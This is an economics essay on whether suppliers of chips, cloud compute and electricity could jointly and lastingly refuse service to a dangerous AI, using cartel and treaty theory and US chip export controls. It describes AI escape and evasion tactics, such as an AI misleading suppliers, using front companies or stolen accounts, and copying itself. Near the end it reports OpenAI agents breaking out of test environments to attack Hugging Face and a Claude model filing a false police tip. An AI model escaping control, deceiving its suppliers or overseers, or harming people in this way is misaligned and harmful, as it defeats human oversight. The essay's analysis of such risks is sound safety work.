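A price cartel creates V, the profit that a member stands to lose by cheating, so a successful cartel gives its members more reason to stay. Refusing to supply an AI creates no profit, which puts the coalition at a disadvantage. V has to come from business that the supplier would have had anyway, and the coalition must find some way to take that business away if the supplier cheats.

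In the running example, g is $12.96 million. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of getting caught, and the supplier ignores the risk of disaster, so that ΔL is zero. Then the condition is

12.96 ≤ 0.1 × (F + V),

so F + V must come to at least $129.6 million.

The offer of about $130 million would tempt a small firm much more than a large one. A cloud company with $1 billion in annual profit would probably refuse, because it would lose that much if the scandal cost it 13 per cent of one year's profit. A firm that owns only the 1,000 chips takes in about $17.5 million a year at the usual rent. If a fifth of that is profit, and the firm is worth ten years' profit, closing it permanently would cost the owner about $35 million. To deter the owner, the coalition would need to add a fine of nearly $95 million, almost three times what the firm is worth.

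Every term has to cover the same period. With a fresh 10 per cent chance each month, the chance of getting caught at least once in a year is about 72 per cent. A supplier that sells every month until it gets caught expects to earn about $93 million over the year, so F + V must again be at least 93/0.72, or roughly $129.6 million. Dividing a single month's gain by 0.72 would give only $18 million, which is far too low. Under these assumptions, a supplier that won't sell for one month also won't sell for a year.

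### What suppliers believe about each other

So far ΔL has been zero. Suppose instead that the chip owner would count a disaster as a personal loss of $1 billion. If the sale raised the chance of disaster by 1.3 percentage points, the owner's expected loss would rise by $13 million. That is more than the $12.96 million, so the coalition wouldn't need any penalty.

If the sale raised the chance of disaster by only one in 10,000, ΔL would be $100,000, and the owner would sell. But if the disaster killed everyone, the sale would cause about 800,000 deaths on average. The owner counts only its own small share of that loss, so leaving safety to each supplier's self-interest can go badly wrong.

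The owner will also ask whether the AI would get its chips from someone else anyway. Let D be the rise in the chance of disaster if the AI gets the chips from anybody, and r the chance that another supplier will provide them if this one doesn't. The owner's sale makes a difference only if nobody else would have sold, so

Δ = (1 − r) × D.

Suppose D is 5 per cent. If the owner is sure that everyone else will refuse, then Δ is also 5 per cent and ΔL is $50 million, so the owner refuses without any threat of punishment. If it thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that somebody else will sell, ΔL drops to $5 million and it sells. The owner switches from refusing to selling when r, the chance that somebody else will sell, reaches 74 per cent. As r approaches 100 per cent, Δ approaches zero, however dangerous the AI is.

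Suppose each of 68 suppliers has good reason to fear the AI and thinks each of the others is 98 per cent reliable. If they act independently, the chance that at least one of the other 67 sells is about 74 per cent (1 − 0.98⁶⁷). All 68 could therefore decide to sell, even though they have only slight doubts about one another.

If DL is larger than g, suppliers refusing an AI face a different problem from the prisoners' dilemma of a one-off price cartel. Each supplier prefers to refuse if it expects all the others to refuse, and prefers to sell if it expects another to sell, so universal refusal and universal selling are both stable. Game theorists call this an assurance game. The suppliers mainly need good evidence that the others are refusing, and an AI would have an obvious motive to tell each of them that others are selling. If DL is smaller than g, the suppliers face a prisoners' dilemma,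 and evidence that others are refusing won't help without penalties for selling.

"Somebody else will do it" is also often a weak excuse for selling. If both suppliers sell, the AI may get twice as many chips. If one refuses, the other might take weeks to agree or get caught first. So Δ seldom falls to zero, but a supplier still has an incentive to sell if Δ is small enough for the payment to outweigh it.

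### When humans act as one player

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, is more hopeful about what humans can do with their leverage. He imagines a very capable AI that cares nothing for people and wants zinc that people own. It can buy the zinc at the market price or steal it. If it steals, people can do nothing or accept a loss to punish it, for example by capping its electricity and compute.

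The AI does best if it steals and nobody responds, less well if it trades, and worst if it steals and gets punished. So it will trade if it expects punishment. People will punish a theft only if the punishment costs them less than letting the theft go, and the AI can work this out in advance. If a theft of zinc would cost people $300 million and punishing it would cost $100 million, the threat of punishment is credible, so the AI will buy the zinc.

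Thompson treats humans as a single player acting through a government, so he assumes the cooperation that a withholding coalition has to achieve. If 100 power and chip companies split the $100 million, each pays $1 million towards a sanction that saves it, say, $3 million. But a company that quietly keeps supplying the AI avoids paying its $1 million, earns whatever the AI pays, and still gets its $3 million if the sanction works without it. If one defector is enough to make the sanction fail, each company also risks wasting its $1 million. The sanction may therefore be well worth its cost to humanity as a whole but not to any individual company.

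He then drops the assumption that people can punish the AI at all. In his bleakest case, the AI is overwhelmingly strong and has only one chance to take what people have. People can still produce just enough to live on, leaving little to steal. The AI must then either look elsewhere or pay in advance for goods that don't yet exist. It pays if it is patient enough. For example, if trade is worth 6 to it and leaving people alone is worth 3, it pays as long as it values the next period at least half as much as this one.

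The withholding Thompson describes looks easier to sustain than a boycott, because anyone who breaks ranks and produces a surplus gets robbed. But people in his account hold back their goods to get a fair price, so he counts it as a success when the AI pays, whereas a coalition that withholds compute or power has failed as soon as one member accepts the AI's money. His result is reassuring about an AI that people would be safe trading with, and much less so about one that would use the chips it bought to become more dangerous.

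### How long the refusal must last

A price cartel can break down and start again. After Saudi Arabia stopped restricting its output in 1985, OPEC's members took more than eight months to agree on limits again, and the oil price fell to a third of its 1980 level. They lost a lot of money, but they could then restrict output again. A coalition that withholds compute or power from an AI may not be able to recover, because in one month with enough chips the AI might copy itself, earn money or buy its own hardware, and stopping the sales would not undo any of that.

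Cutting the power stops an AI without getting rid of it. A copy of the weights on a disk uses no electricity and can be run later. The coalition would have to keep refusing until people had found every copy or some other way to make the AI harmless, and nobody could say in advance how long that would take.

The Arab producers struggled to sustain a much shorter refusal. Saudi Arabia first demanded that Israel withdraw fully from the territories it had occupied, but by December it wanted only a gradual withdrawal. The embargo on the United States ended in March 1974. Algeria, which had helped start the embargo on the Netherlands, was by then trying to end it, but Saudi Arabia and Kuwait kept it going until July, long after it had stopped affecting Dutch supplies. Members of a withholding coalition could easily disagree in the same way about whether the danger had passed.

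Small monthly risks also add up. If there is a 1 per cent chance each month that some supplier gives in, the chance that at least one gives in within five years is 45 per cent. To keep the five-year risk to about 6 per cent, the monthly risk has to be 0.1 per cent.

Meanwhile the AI may come to need its suppliers less. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, uses a bargaining model to find when an AI that doesn't care about people would still leave them at least as well off as they were before AI. Either the AI must depend on what people supply, or people must be able to cause it losses that are large compared with what it can produce. Suppose AI makes the resources in human hands four times as productive. People then need a quarter of all resources to be as well off as before. If the AI would be more than three quarters as productive without people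 as with them, it has no reason to leave them that much, unless they can hurt it in some other way.

Mohseni assumes, rather than derives, that this dependence fades as AI becomes more capable. It might not fade if people keep finding new tasks that AI needs them for, and Cotra and Lee's disagreement over self-sufficient AI shows how uncertain the timing is. If Mohseni is right, the coalition's threat is strongest at the start. An AI that expects to get stronger has a reason to promise good behaviour now and break the promise later, so any deal to end the refusal early is hard to trust.

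## How many suppliers must take part

Most economists expect a small cartel to hold together better than a large one, and in some of their models the limit is three or four firms. Real cartels have often been much larger, though the large ones usually had help. A coalition against an AI has the further problem that there are many suppliers of the kind that could stop the AI quickly.

### Why theory favours small groups

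Friedman's threshold of 1 − 1/n rises with the number of members, so a larger cartel must react faster to cheating. At an interest rate of 12 per cent a year, three members could take about three and a half years to react, while ten would have 11 months and a hundred about a month.

The deadlines depend on members punishing a cheat by going back to competition, which a withholding coalition can't do. Friedman also took membership as given. Selten, in *A Simple Model of Imperfect Competition* (1973), asked whether firms would join at all. In his model, the firms are identical and the price falls steadily as total sales rise. Each firm first decides whether to attend cartel talks, without knowing what the others will do. Those that attend can agree on binding sales quotas. Then every firm, inside or outside the cartel, chooses how much to sell.

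Suppose a cartel of all n firms would earn $100 in total, so that each member gets $100/n. If one firm stays out, the others do best by jointly selling as much as a monopolist would. The outsider then sells half that amount on top, which halves the profit on each unit, and it earns $25. A firm is therefore willing to join if $100/n is at least $25, which is true for up to four firms. With five, each member of the full cartel would get $20, so each firm would rather be the outsider. Selten calculated that a worthwhile cartel forms with certainty among two to four firms, 22 per cent of the time among five, and about 1 per cent of the time among six. With ten or more firms, the chance is below 0.01 per cent.

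The drop is so steep partly because Selten required identical firms to behave identically. With five firms, an arrangement in which four join and one stays out would also be stable. The four would earn $12.50 each, compared with $11.11 without a cartel, while the outsider would earn $25. Selten ruled out this arrangement because no firm has more reason than the others to accept the worse role. Real firms do sometimes accept it, especially if they are bigger than the rest. His model also assumes that members keep their agreements, so the difficulty lies entirely in getting firms to join.

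d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, set out the two tests that economists still use. A cartel is internally stable if no member would earn more by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would earn more by joining. In their model the cartel sets the price and outsiders sell as much as they like at that price. Outsiders always earn more than members, since they get the same price without holding back. A member may stay anyway, because its departure would push the price down.

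In their worked example, only a cartel of three firms passes both tests, however many firms the industry has. The figures below use their demand and cost curves for an industry of ten firms, with profits scaled so that each firm would earn $100 if all ten competed.

| Cartel members, out of ten firms | Profit of each member | Profit of a member that leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $133.33 | $157.23 |
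| 4 | $104.17 | $104.66 |
| 3 | $102.30 | $102.03 |

A cartel of all ten firms would raise each firm's profit by a third, but any member could earn more by leaving. Firms have a reason to leave until only three remain, and those three earn about 2 per cent more than they would under competition. The seven outsiders earn slightly more than the three members without giving up anything.

### Agreements without an enforcer

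Environmental agreements are a closer parallel to a withholding coalition than price cartels are, because everybody benefits from cleaner air whether or not they signed. Barrett (1994) concluded in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* that agreements with no outside enforcer achieve little when many countries share the resource. A review by Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026), *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, reports that the stable agreement in that paper and similar work from the time typically has two or three members. Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis (2006) found in *Stable International Environmental Agreements* that when more than four countries are involved, the only stable agreement has two, three or four signatories. These signatories are almost as badly off as they would be under the worst possible size of agreement.

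These models usually treat countries as identical. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza (2018), in *International Environmental Agreements*, let countries differ in how much pollution hurts them, and the stable coalition didn't grow. Sometimes the differences broke up an agreement that identical countries would have kept. They also note that Barrett's 1994 model allows very large coalitions, even full ones, but only if countries can clean up more in a year than they emit.

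The limit of three or four does not apply to every problem. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, found that the workable number of countries may be fewer than three or as many as 200. He also found that around 200 countries can sustain full cooperation only when they gain little from it. That is discouraging if the danger is an AI that might kill people everywhere, because countries would gain a lot from preventing it.

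In the environmental models, each country's effort helps a little, so a country can leave and still benefit from what the others achieve. But if an AI needs only one seller, a supplier that leaves the coalition and sells to the AI makes the others' refusal useless, so it can't free-ride on them. A supplier that fears the AI enough, and trusts all the others to refuse, therefore has a better reason to stay than a country in a climate treaty does. If the AI needs several sellers, free-riding becomes possible again.

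### Large cartels that lasted

Richard Posner's 1970 study of American price-fixing cases doesn't support the simple theory that large cartels fail sooner. According to Levenstein and Suslow's survey, 52 per cent of the 79 cartels with ten or fewer members lasted six years or more, compared with 64 per cent of the 28 larger ones. With so few cases, the gap could easily be chance. Posner counted from the start of each conspiracy to the day prosecutors filed a complaint, so part of a cartel's recorded duration may only reflect how long it went unnoticed.

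The number of firms could also be misleading because a successful cartel keeps weak firms in business, so some industries may have many firms because they had a cartel. An industry with only two or three firms may not need an explicit agreement to keep prices high, in which case prosecutors would have no agreement to find.

Some studies do find that concentration helps. George Hay and Daniel Kelley found that most conspiracies lasting ten years or more were in highly concentrated markets. Three other studies in the survey found that cartels lasted longer when their members controlled more of the market. This result matters more than Posner's count of members for a coalition against an AI, since the AI could buy from suppliers outside the coalition.

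Large cartels rarely organize themselves without outside help. The international cartels that prosecutors have caught since the 1990s had between two and several hundred members. Levenstein and Suslow found that a trade association or a government did much of the organizing in every case with more than about half a dozen firms. Associations were involved in 44 per cent of the cartels Posner studied. George Symeonidis studied 394 British industries, of which only about 30 seem to have had cartels without a trade association.

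Cartels with many members have had mixed success. Between 70 and 100 coal producers kept one cartel going for 20 years, and a Swedish beer cartel lasted 50 years in an industry where the number of participants ranged from 23 to 193. But a tea agreement covering 349 participants in three countries lasted only a few years at a time. More than 500 American brewers had a cartel for nine years after Prohibition but fought price wars every year.

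*Swimming in Dark Water* (2026) describes a recent case that comes closer to a boycott, a cartel of road builders that included 16 of the 17 firms in its market. Its rules forbade members to sell asphalt and other essential materials to outsiders. Twelve of the builders controlled 60 to 80 per cent of the asphalt supply, and the ban effectively shut outsiders out of the market.

So more than a dozen firms can together refuse to supply a buyer, even if they don't control the whole supply. But the road builders were withholding asphalt from their own competitors, which made each of them richer. Asphalt also has to be hot when a crew lays it, so a builder can't order it from far away, whereas an AI can rent chips on another continent as easily as nearby ones.

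An experiment with AI sellers gave a result much like Selten's. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), copies of a language model set prices in a simulated market, with ten runs for each number of sellers. Two sellers reached stable collusion after 195 rounds on average, three after 208 and four after 542. Five sellers never did within 1,000 rounds. The match with Selten's dividing line is probably a coincidence. His firms fail to collude because each would rather stay outside a binding agreement, while these agents had no agreement to join and had to reach high prices by watching one another. The five sellers might have colluded if they had been given more rounds or allowed to talk.

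### Two recent arguments about numbers

*On Collusion and the Number of Firms* (Coleff and Rubbini, 2025), a preliminary draft, argues that firms can gain more from collusion when there are more of them, because competition in a crowded market leaves each firm little profit. In one example, two firms each earn $16 if they compete and $18 if they collude, a gain of 12.5 per cent. With eleven firms in the same market, each earns $1 by competing and $3.27 by colluding, more than three times as much. The paper deliberately leaves out the cost of coordinating and monitoring a large group, which Coleff and Rubbini agree probably rises with the number of firms.

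This argument is a reason to expect more price cartels in crowded industries, but it also suggests that a withholding coalition would be harder to sustain in them. A supplier caught selling to the AI loses its honest business, which is V in the compliance condition. In the example, a firm in an eleven-firm market has one-sixteenth as much competitive profit to lose as a firm in a two-firm market, while the AI's money is worth the same to both. Small firms in a crowded rental market should therefore be the easiest for an AI to tempt.

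Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025), in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, studied how much damage a single defector does. They imagine N sellers whose AI agents keep prices high, in an arrangement that no agent can gain much by abandoning. Then a person takes over the pricing for one seller and uses a simple rule that does about as well, in the long run, as the best fixed price would have done. If that seller was earning no more than the median, the average market price falls to at most

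(ln N + 1)/N

of the highest possible price, where ln is the natural logarithm. That comes to 33 per cent with ten sellers and about 6 per cent with a hundred. If M sellers switch, whichever they are, the limit is M/e^(M−1). Five of them bring the price down to 9 per cent or less, even in a very large market.

These results apply to agents that fixed their strategies before anybody switched. Collina and colleagues show that if the agents can tell who has defected and adapt, the price can stay high no matter how many sellers there are. A withholding coalition can't rely on adapting, because the defector's chips still run the AI however the other members respond.

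### Why a supplier might not sign

If a voluntary coalition sets a fine large enough to stop its members from cheating, it gives small suppliers a strong reason not to join. In the running example, the coalition needed a fine of nearly $95 million to deter cheating by a firm that owned only the 1,000 chips. If that firm never joined, the coalition couldn't fine it, and it could sell to the AI openly.

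Barrett came to a similar view about treaties in 1998, concluding that the obstacle to international cooperation is stopping countries from free-riding rather than making signatories comply. In an example from Grabisch and colleagues, a charge for leaving an agreement can make the stable coalition larger. Such a charge might also deter firms from joining, much as the fine would.

The coalition could instead write its agreement to take effect only once, say, 95 per cent of suppliers have signed. Climate economists have studied such rules, which they call ratification thresholds. Each signature then matters more, because a firm that holds out may stop the agreement from taking effect. But the last few firms needed could demand a high price for signing. The 5 per cent who never sign would also be the only sellers left, so the AI would take all its business to them. Similarly, outsiders in d'Aspremont's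 model do best when nearly everybody else has joined. A law that covers every supplier avoids the problem, at least within one country.

### Who would have to refuse

The number of suppliers a coalition needs depends on which part of the AI's supply it tries to cut off. The numbers below are rough, and they change every year.

| Suppliers | Number of firms | How soon a complete refusal would stop a running AI |
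|---|---|---|
| Makers of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on chips | 1 | Many years |
| Makers of advanced AI chips | 3 or 4 | Years, as installed chips wear out |
| Large cloud companies | About 10 | Minutes |
| Smaller firms that rent out AI chips | A couple of hundred | Minutes |
| Power producers | Thousands | Hours or days, once backup fuel runs out |

ASML, a Dutch company at the top of the supply chain, is the only seller of chipmaking machines that use extreme ultraviolet light. TSMC, Samsung and Intel run the most advanced chip factories, with China's SMIC some way behind. Both levels of the chain have few enough firms to cooperate by Selten's standard. But if ASML stopped selling, the machines it has already delivered would keep printing chips, at least until they needed its spare parts and engineers. If the chipmakers stopped too, an AI could still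 run for years on the chips it already had.

If an AI is running on their machines, cloud companies and chip-rental firms can turn it off within minutes. There are a couple of hundred of these companies, but other organizations could sell compute too. A thousand AI chips cost tens of millions of dollars, which many universities, banks and carmakers can afford, and any of them could rent out its machines when they were idle. A coalition that signed up every cloud company could still fail if one carmaker rented its idle machines to the AI.

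Electricity has the most suppliers, with more than 10,000 power plants large enough to feed the grid and about 3,000 utilities in the United States alone. But a given data centre usually depends on its own generators and one utility. If people know where the AI is running, the coalition needs only that utility and the site's owner. It would need the other suppliers only if the AI could move or its location were unknown.

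The number of suppliers that must take part also depends heavily on the size of the AI. Perhaps ten or twenty companies in the world could supply a million chips, and a coalition works best with members that are this few and quick to act. Several hundred companies, probably more, could supply a thousand chips. This is one reason to worry about AI systems needing fewer chips to run, even if they don't become more capable.

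### If each member is 99 per cent reliable

Suppose each member of a coalition has a 1 per cent chance of defecting while the coalition lasts, members decide independently, and one defector is enough to supply the AI. The chance that nobody defects is 0.99ⁿ, where n is the number of members. That is 90 per cent for 10 members, 37 per cent for 100, and 5 per cent for 300. For a coalition of 300 to have a 90 per cent chance, each member's risk of defecting would have to fall to about one in 2,850.

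If each supplier has the same 1 per cent chance of breaking the refusal, there is a 96 per cent chance that all of the few makers of advanced chips refuse, but only a 12 per cent chance that all of the roughly 210 clouds and rental firms do. Complete refusal by either group would cut off the AI. The chipmakers are more likely to hold together, but their refusal would take years to work.

The 1 per cent is made up, and the assumption of independence is wrong in ways that can make a coalition look either more or less stable than it is. Members are likely to be tempted at the same time, because a recession, a court ruling or a rumour that somebody else has given in would affect them all. Suppose each member has a 0.1 per cent chance of defecting in calm conditions, which hold nine times out of ten, and a 9.1 per cent chance when a shared shock hits. The average is still 1 per cent, but the chance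 that none of 300 members defects rises from 5 per cent to 67 per cent, because most defections now happen together, when one alone would have broken the coalition. Assuming independence can make a large coalition look much more fragile than it is.

Other mistakes in the assumption make the coalition look too strong. Each member's risk of defecting probably grows with the size of the group, since a supplier with 299 fellow members has more reason to think that one of them will sell anyway. The risk also differs between members. If 99 firms each have a 0.1 per cent chance of defecting and the hundredth, close to bankruptcy, has a 50 per cent chance, the whole coalition holds only 45 per cent of the time. An AI looking for a seller would presumably start with that firm. It could also create the shared shock itself by making every member an offer on the same morning.

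A coalition can survive some defections if the AI needs several sellers at once. If each of 300 members independently has a 1 per cent chance of defecting, the chance that at least one defects is 95 per cent, but the chance that at least five do is 18 per cent. However, members may defect because they know the coalition can survive it. A supplier who believes that the AI needs five sellers, and that everyone else is refusing, may conclude that selling is safe. The next three can reason the same way, since only the fifth sale is dangerous. The coalition might therefore lose four members and then depend on every one that remains, as a coalition against a small AI that needs only one seller does from the start.

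## Whether members can tell who is still supplying the AI

A supplier that fears an AI has good reason to refuse it while the other suppliers refuse too. That reason weakens as soon as the supplier suspects that another is selling to the AI, so a withholding coalition needs a way to check. Economists have studied how cartels check on their members, but most of the cartels' methods rely on clues that a refused buyer doesn't leave.

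### Guessing from lost customers

Stigler argued that a cartel can detect secret discounts by watching which sellers gain customers. But customers also switch sellers for ordinary reasons, so a seller has to judge whether it is losing more of them than chance would explain.

Carlton and Peltzman (2010), in *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly*, use dice to illustrate how chance can hide cheating. Six sellers charge the same price, and each of 60 buyers rolls a die every week to decide where to buy one unit. A seller averages ten sales a week, but in about one week in five it makes fewer than eight even though nobody has cheated. If a rival lures away a tenth of its customers, its average falls to nine. Because its weekly sales typically vary by about three either way, it would need some 33 weeks of records to clearly distinguish the loss from bad luck. With four sellers instead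 of six, 20 weeks would be enough.

Stigler calculated how much business a cartel member could take from its rivals by cheating without arousing suspicion. In his model, sellers become suspicious when they lose unusually many regular customers while one rival gains unusually many, which happens by chance about one time in ten. If there are 100 buyers and 95 per cent of them normally stay with their seller, a cheat can take extra sales worth about 4 per cent of an average seller's business from each rival. The total is about 9 per cent with two rivals and about 38 per cent with nine, because each rival loses too little to notice. This is another reason why large cartels are fragile.

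A cartel member that secretly gives discounts to many customers is much more likely to be caught. If rivals have a 1 per cent chance of hearing about any one discount, they have a 63 per cent chance of hearing about at least one of 100. Stigler concluded that cartels can hold their price more easily against small buyers than large ones, and have great trouble with large buyers that keep changing. They do best against governments that open sealed bids in public, because everybody can see who charged what. On Stigler's account, renting 1,000 chips to an AI once would be about the hardest kind of cheating to detect, because the AI is a large new buyer making a single private deal.

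### Price wars as an alarm

In the price-war model of Green and Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984), firms agree on a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed time, whether or not anybody has cheated, and then resume colluding.

Suppose the price has a 5 per cent chance of falling below the trigger in a normal week, and that a firm which overproduces raises the chance to 8 per cent. If a price war costs each firm $1 million in lost profit, overproducing adds $30,000 a week to its expected losses, so a firm that would gain less than that has no incentive to overproduce. Outside price wars, the price still falls below the trigger by chance about once every 20 weeks, which starts a price war even though no firm has overproduced. In the model, all the firms know that nobody ever cheats, but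 they fight the price wars anyway because nothing would deter cheating if they ignored low prices.

Economists have tested the idea mainly on the Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of railroads that hauled grain and other freight east from Chicago in the 1880s, before the United States had a federal antitrust law. Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, used weekly data from 1880 to 1886 and found that changes in cost and demand alone could not explain the movements in freight rates. A model in which the railroads switched between colluding and competing fitted the data better.

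A cartel that disciplines its members and one that keeps collapsing would both show spells of low prices, so Porter's result doesn't settle whether the price wars held the cartel together. The triggers of the price wars are more informative. Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, re-examined the same cartel and found some support for Green and Porter's explanation. Mariuzzo and Walsh (2009), in *Corn Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee*, added data on commodity markets and rival transport, and found that unexpected shocks in the commodity market triggered the unstable periods. That fits a cartel that mistakes bad luck for cheating, but it doesn't rule out real cheating, which MacAvoy blamed for the failure of the railway cartels.

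### Cartels that check directly

The successful cartels in the survey by Levenstein and Suslow relied more on joint sales offices and regular reports than on price wars, which are expensive. Members that sell through a joint office have no customers of their own to offer secret discounts. Executives in such cartels often set policy and leave the more frequent monitoring and bargaining to lower-level managers.

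*Cheap talk, monitoring and collusion* (Spector, 2020) describes how cartels prosecuted by the European Commission monitored their members' sales. Members of the citric acid cartel sent their tonnage to the office of their trade association's president by the seventh of each month. The office compiled the figures and telephoned each member with the breakdown by firm and region. The vitamin producers exchanged sales figures weekly. In several of these cartels, nobody could verify the figures for about a year, until a firm published its annual report or auditors checked its books. A Swiss accounting firm audited the citric acid figures.

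Such reports help even though a firm that secretly undercuts the others could also lie about its sales. Spector argues that this is because lying is easier to prove than undercutting. A firm that gains customers can say it was lucky, but if it reports 1,000 tonnes and the audit finds 1,500, it has no excuse. The others can therefore threaten a price war over lies without having to fight one. If that threat keeps the reports honest, firms learn quickly when one of them is selling too much, and that firm can give back the extra share.

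One of the best records of a cartel at work comes from the American sugar refiners. In December 1927, 14 firms with nearly all of the country's cane sugar refining capacity formed the Sugar Institute, which lasted until the Supreme Court ruled its practices illegal in 1936. Louis Placé, an executive, took more than 500 pages of notes on its meetings between January 1929 and mid-1930. *Rules, Communication and Collusion* (Genesove and Mullin, 2001) uses these notes to study how the refiners held one another to their agreement.

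The sugar refiners never directly fixed a price or a quota, but they standardized nearly all their other terms of sale. They banned quantity discounts, long-term contracts and allowances for returned sugar bags, and they had to report every sale of damaged sugar. Once they all sold on the same terms, a refiner had few ways to hide a price cut. At weekly meetings they announced plans that might otherwise look like cheating, and argued about whether somebody had cheated. The Institute also used private investigations and audits to enforce a rule against brokers who also stored sugar. The refiners' margin, as a share of the price, more than doubled.

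Some refiners cheated anyway. The others usually let an occasional breach pass, matched open or persistent ones, and retaliated harshly only when the cheating was massive. Contrary to Stigler's theory, they didn't infer cheating from changes in market share, presumably because they could ask. But Genesove and Mullin's *The Sugar Institute Learns to Organize Information Exchange* points out that a trade association has less power to audit its members than a company has over its own divisions. None of this applied to outside suppliers. Refined sugar imports, mostly from Cuba, rose from under half a per cent of American consumption to almost 15 per cent in 1933, and Coca-Cola, the largest buyer, switched to foreign sugar entirely.

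### What a refused buyer gives away

A member that cheats on a price cartel takes customers from the other members, so they have a reason to investigate and some evidence to start from. If a member of a withholding coalition sells to the AI, no other member loses a customer, because they had all refused to supply it. Members couldn't detect the sale from market prices either, because a buyer renting 1,000 of the more than ten million chips in use worldwide would barely move the rental price, even if it paid ten times the usual rate.

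The coalition's main evidence of a breach would be that the AI is still running, which people may notice if it sends messages, moves money or breaks into computers. This wouldn't identify the supplier. It may not even show a breach, because the AI could be running on chips it already owned or on those of a firm that never joined. If the AI avoided visible activity, members might have no evidence that it was running.

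To find the supplier, the coalition would have to check its members one by one, and even a good check would flag innocent firms. Suppose one of 300 suppliers is selling to the AI, and a check flags a guilty firm 90 per cent of the time and an innocent one 1 per cent of the time. It would flag about three innocent firms, so a flagged firm would have only a 23 per cent chance of being guilty. If a second check with independent errors also flagged the firm, that chance would rise to 96 per cent, but a second check that relied on the same records would probably repeat the first one's mistakes.

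The AI could also mislead the coalition. Stigler wrote that buyers often make up offers from other sellers to see how their suppliers react, and that a suspected price-cutter will claim to be innocent or blame a disobedient subordinate. Sugar refiners could settle such claims at their next weekly meeting, but an AI's potential suppliers are spread over several continents, and many compete with one another and have reason to keep their customer lists private.

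### Suppliers who don't know

A company that provides chips or electricity might supply the AI without knowing it. It could rent machines to an ordinary-looking company that is buying for the AI, or the AI could be using an honest customer's stolen account. Cartel theory leaves this case out, because a firm that cheats by cutting its price knows that it is cheating.

The compliance condition assumes that a supplier weighs what it gains by selling to the AI against what it risks, but a supplier that doesn't know whom it is serving never makes that comparison. The AI could also pay this supplier the usual rent of $1.44 million instead of offering ten times as much. A large penalty for selling to the AI would deter this supplier only by making it check its customers more carefully.

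That incentive may be weak. Suppose one in 10,000 large customers is a front for the AI, and a thorough check costs $1,000 and exposes half of the fronts. Checking 20,000 customers would then cost $20 million and prevent one unknowing sale on average. A supplier that cared only about money would skip the checks unless it expected such a sale to cost it at least $20 million, which would require a penalty of at least $200 million if it had a 10 per cent chance of getting caught. It is probably cheaper to make the checks compulsory and inspect whether suppliers do them than to rely on penalties for sales. An inspector can open any customer's file, while actual sales to a rogue AI might be too rare for any supplier to be punished as an example to the others.

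The 2026 breach of Hugging Face put the company in roughly this position. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had hijacked users' accounts and were probing the site for weaknesses as early as May, nearly two months before the main attack. Hugging Face was therefore serving a misbehaving AI through its own users' accounts.

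The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* dates the attack itself to 9–13 July and reports that one of the agents carried out more than 17,600 hacking actions after about two and a half days in the system. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, said that the company had detected the intrusion that week and that an autonomous AI agent had driven it from start to finish, but the company did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI identified the models as its own five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

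OpenAI says its security team spotted the odd behaviour independently of Hugging Face and the two companies then got in touch, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*. But *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and getting out of their test environments, so it could have spotted the behaviour sooner.

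A much smaller incident stayed hidden for about as long. In July 2026 an Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, and the tip was marked as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune.

Two incidents can't establish a typical delay. But if half of all breaches went unnoticed for 60 days, and the chance of noticing was the same every day, the coalition would catch only about 29 per cent of month-long rentals before they ended. That may be optimistic, because OpenAI and Anthropic were checking their own models and had their own records. A coalition looking for an escaped AI would have to rely on its suppliers' records, and one of those suppliers might have a reason to hide its own.

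### The controls on AI chips for China

The closest existing analogue to a withholding coalition is the American effort to keep advanced AI chips from China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, has been expanding it since October 2022. Compliance is mandatory for Nvidia and AMD, which design most of the chips covered, and for anyone abroad who resells them.

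Chipmakers have given up a lot of business. Nvidia told investors in May 2025 that a new licence requirement had kept it from shipping $2.5 billion of H20 chips in one quarter and would cost it about $8 billion in sales in the next. AMD expected to lose about $1.5 billion that year. Data-centre owners outside China gave up much less, because Chinese companies could still rent chips from them remotely. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that BIS was preparing to stop this. Since BIS did so in November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers have delayed or cancelled, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of its data.

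SemiAnalysis also says that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. At roughly 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that would be about a million chips. The controls may still have slowed Chinese AI companies, which would probably have bought far more without them, and a government that wants to stay ahead of a rival could count that as success. But a coalition against the AI in the running example, which needs only 1,000 chips, would have failed if a thousandth as many had leaked.

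The best-known suspect is Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company. The Commerce and Justice Departments began investigating it in 2024, during a wider inquiry into foreign companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, and says that some of the chips may have gone to China. McQue's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports that Megaspeed is also suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips.

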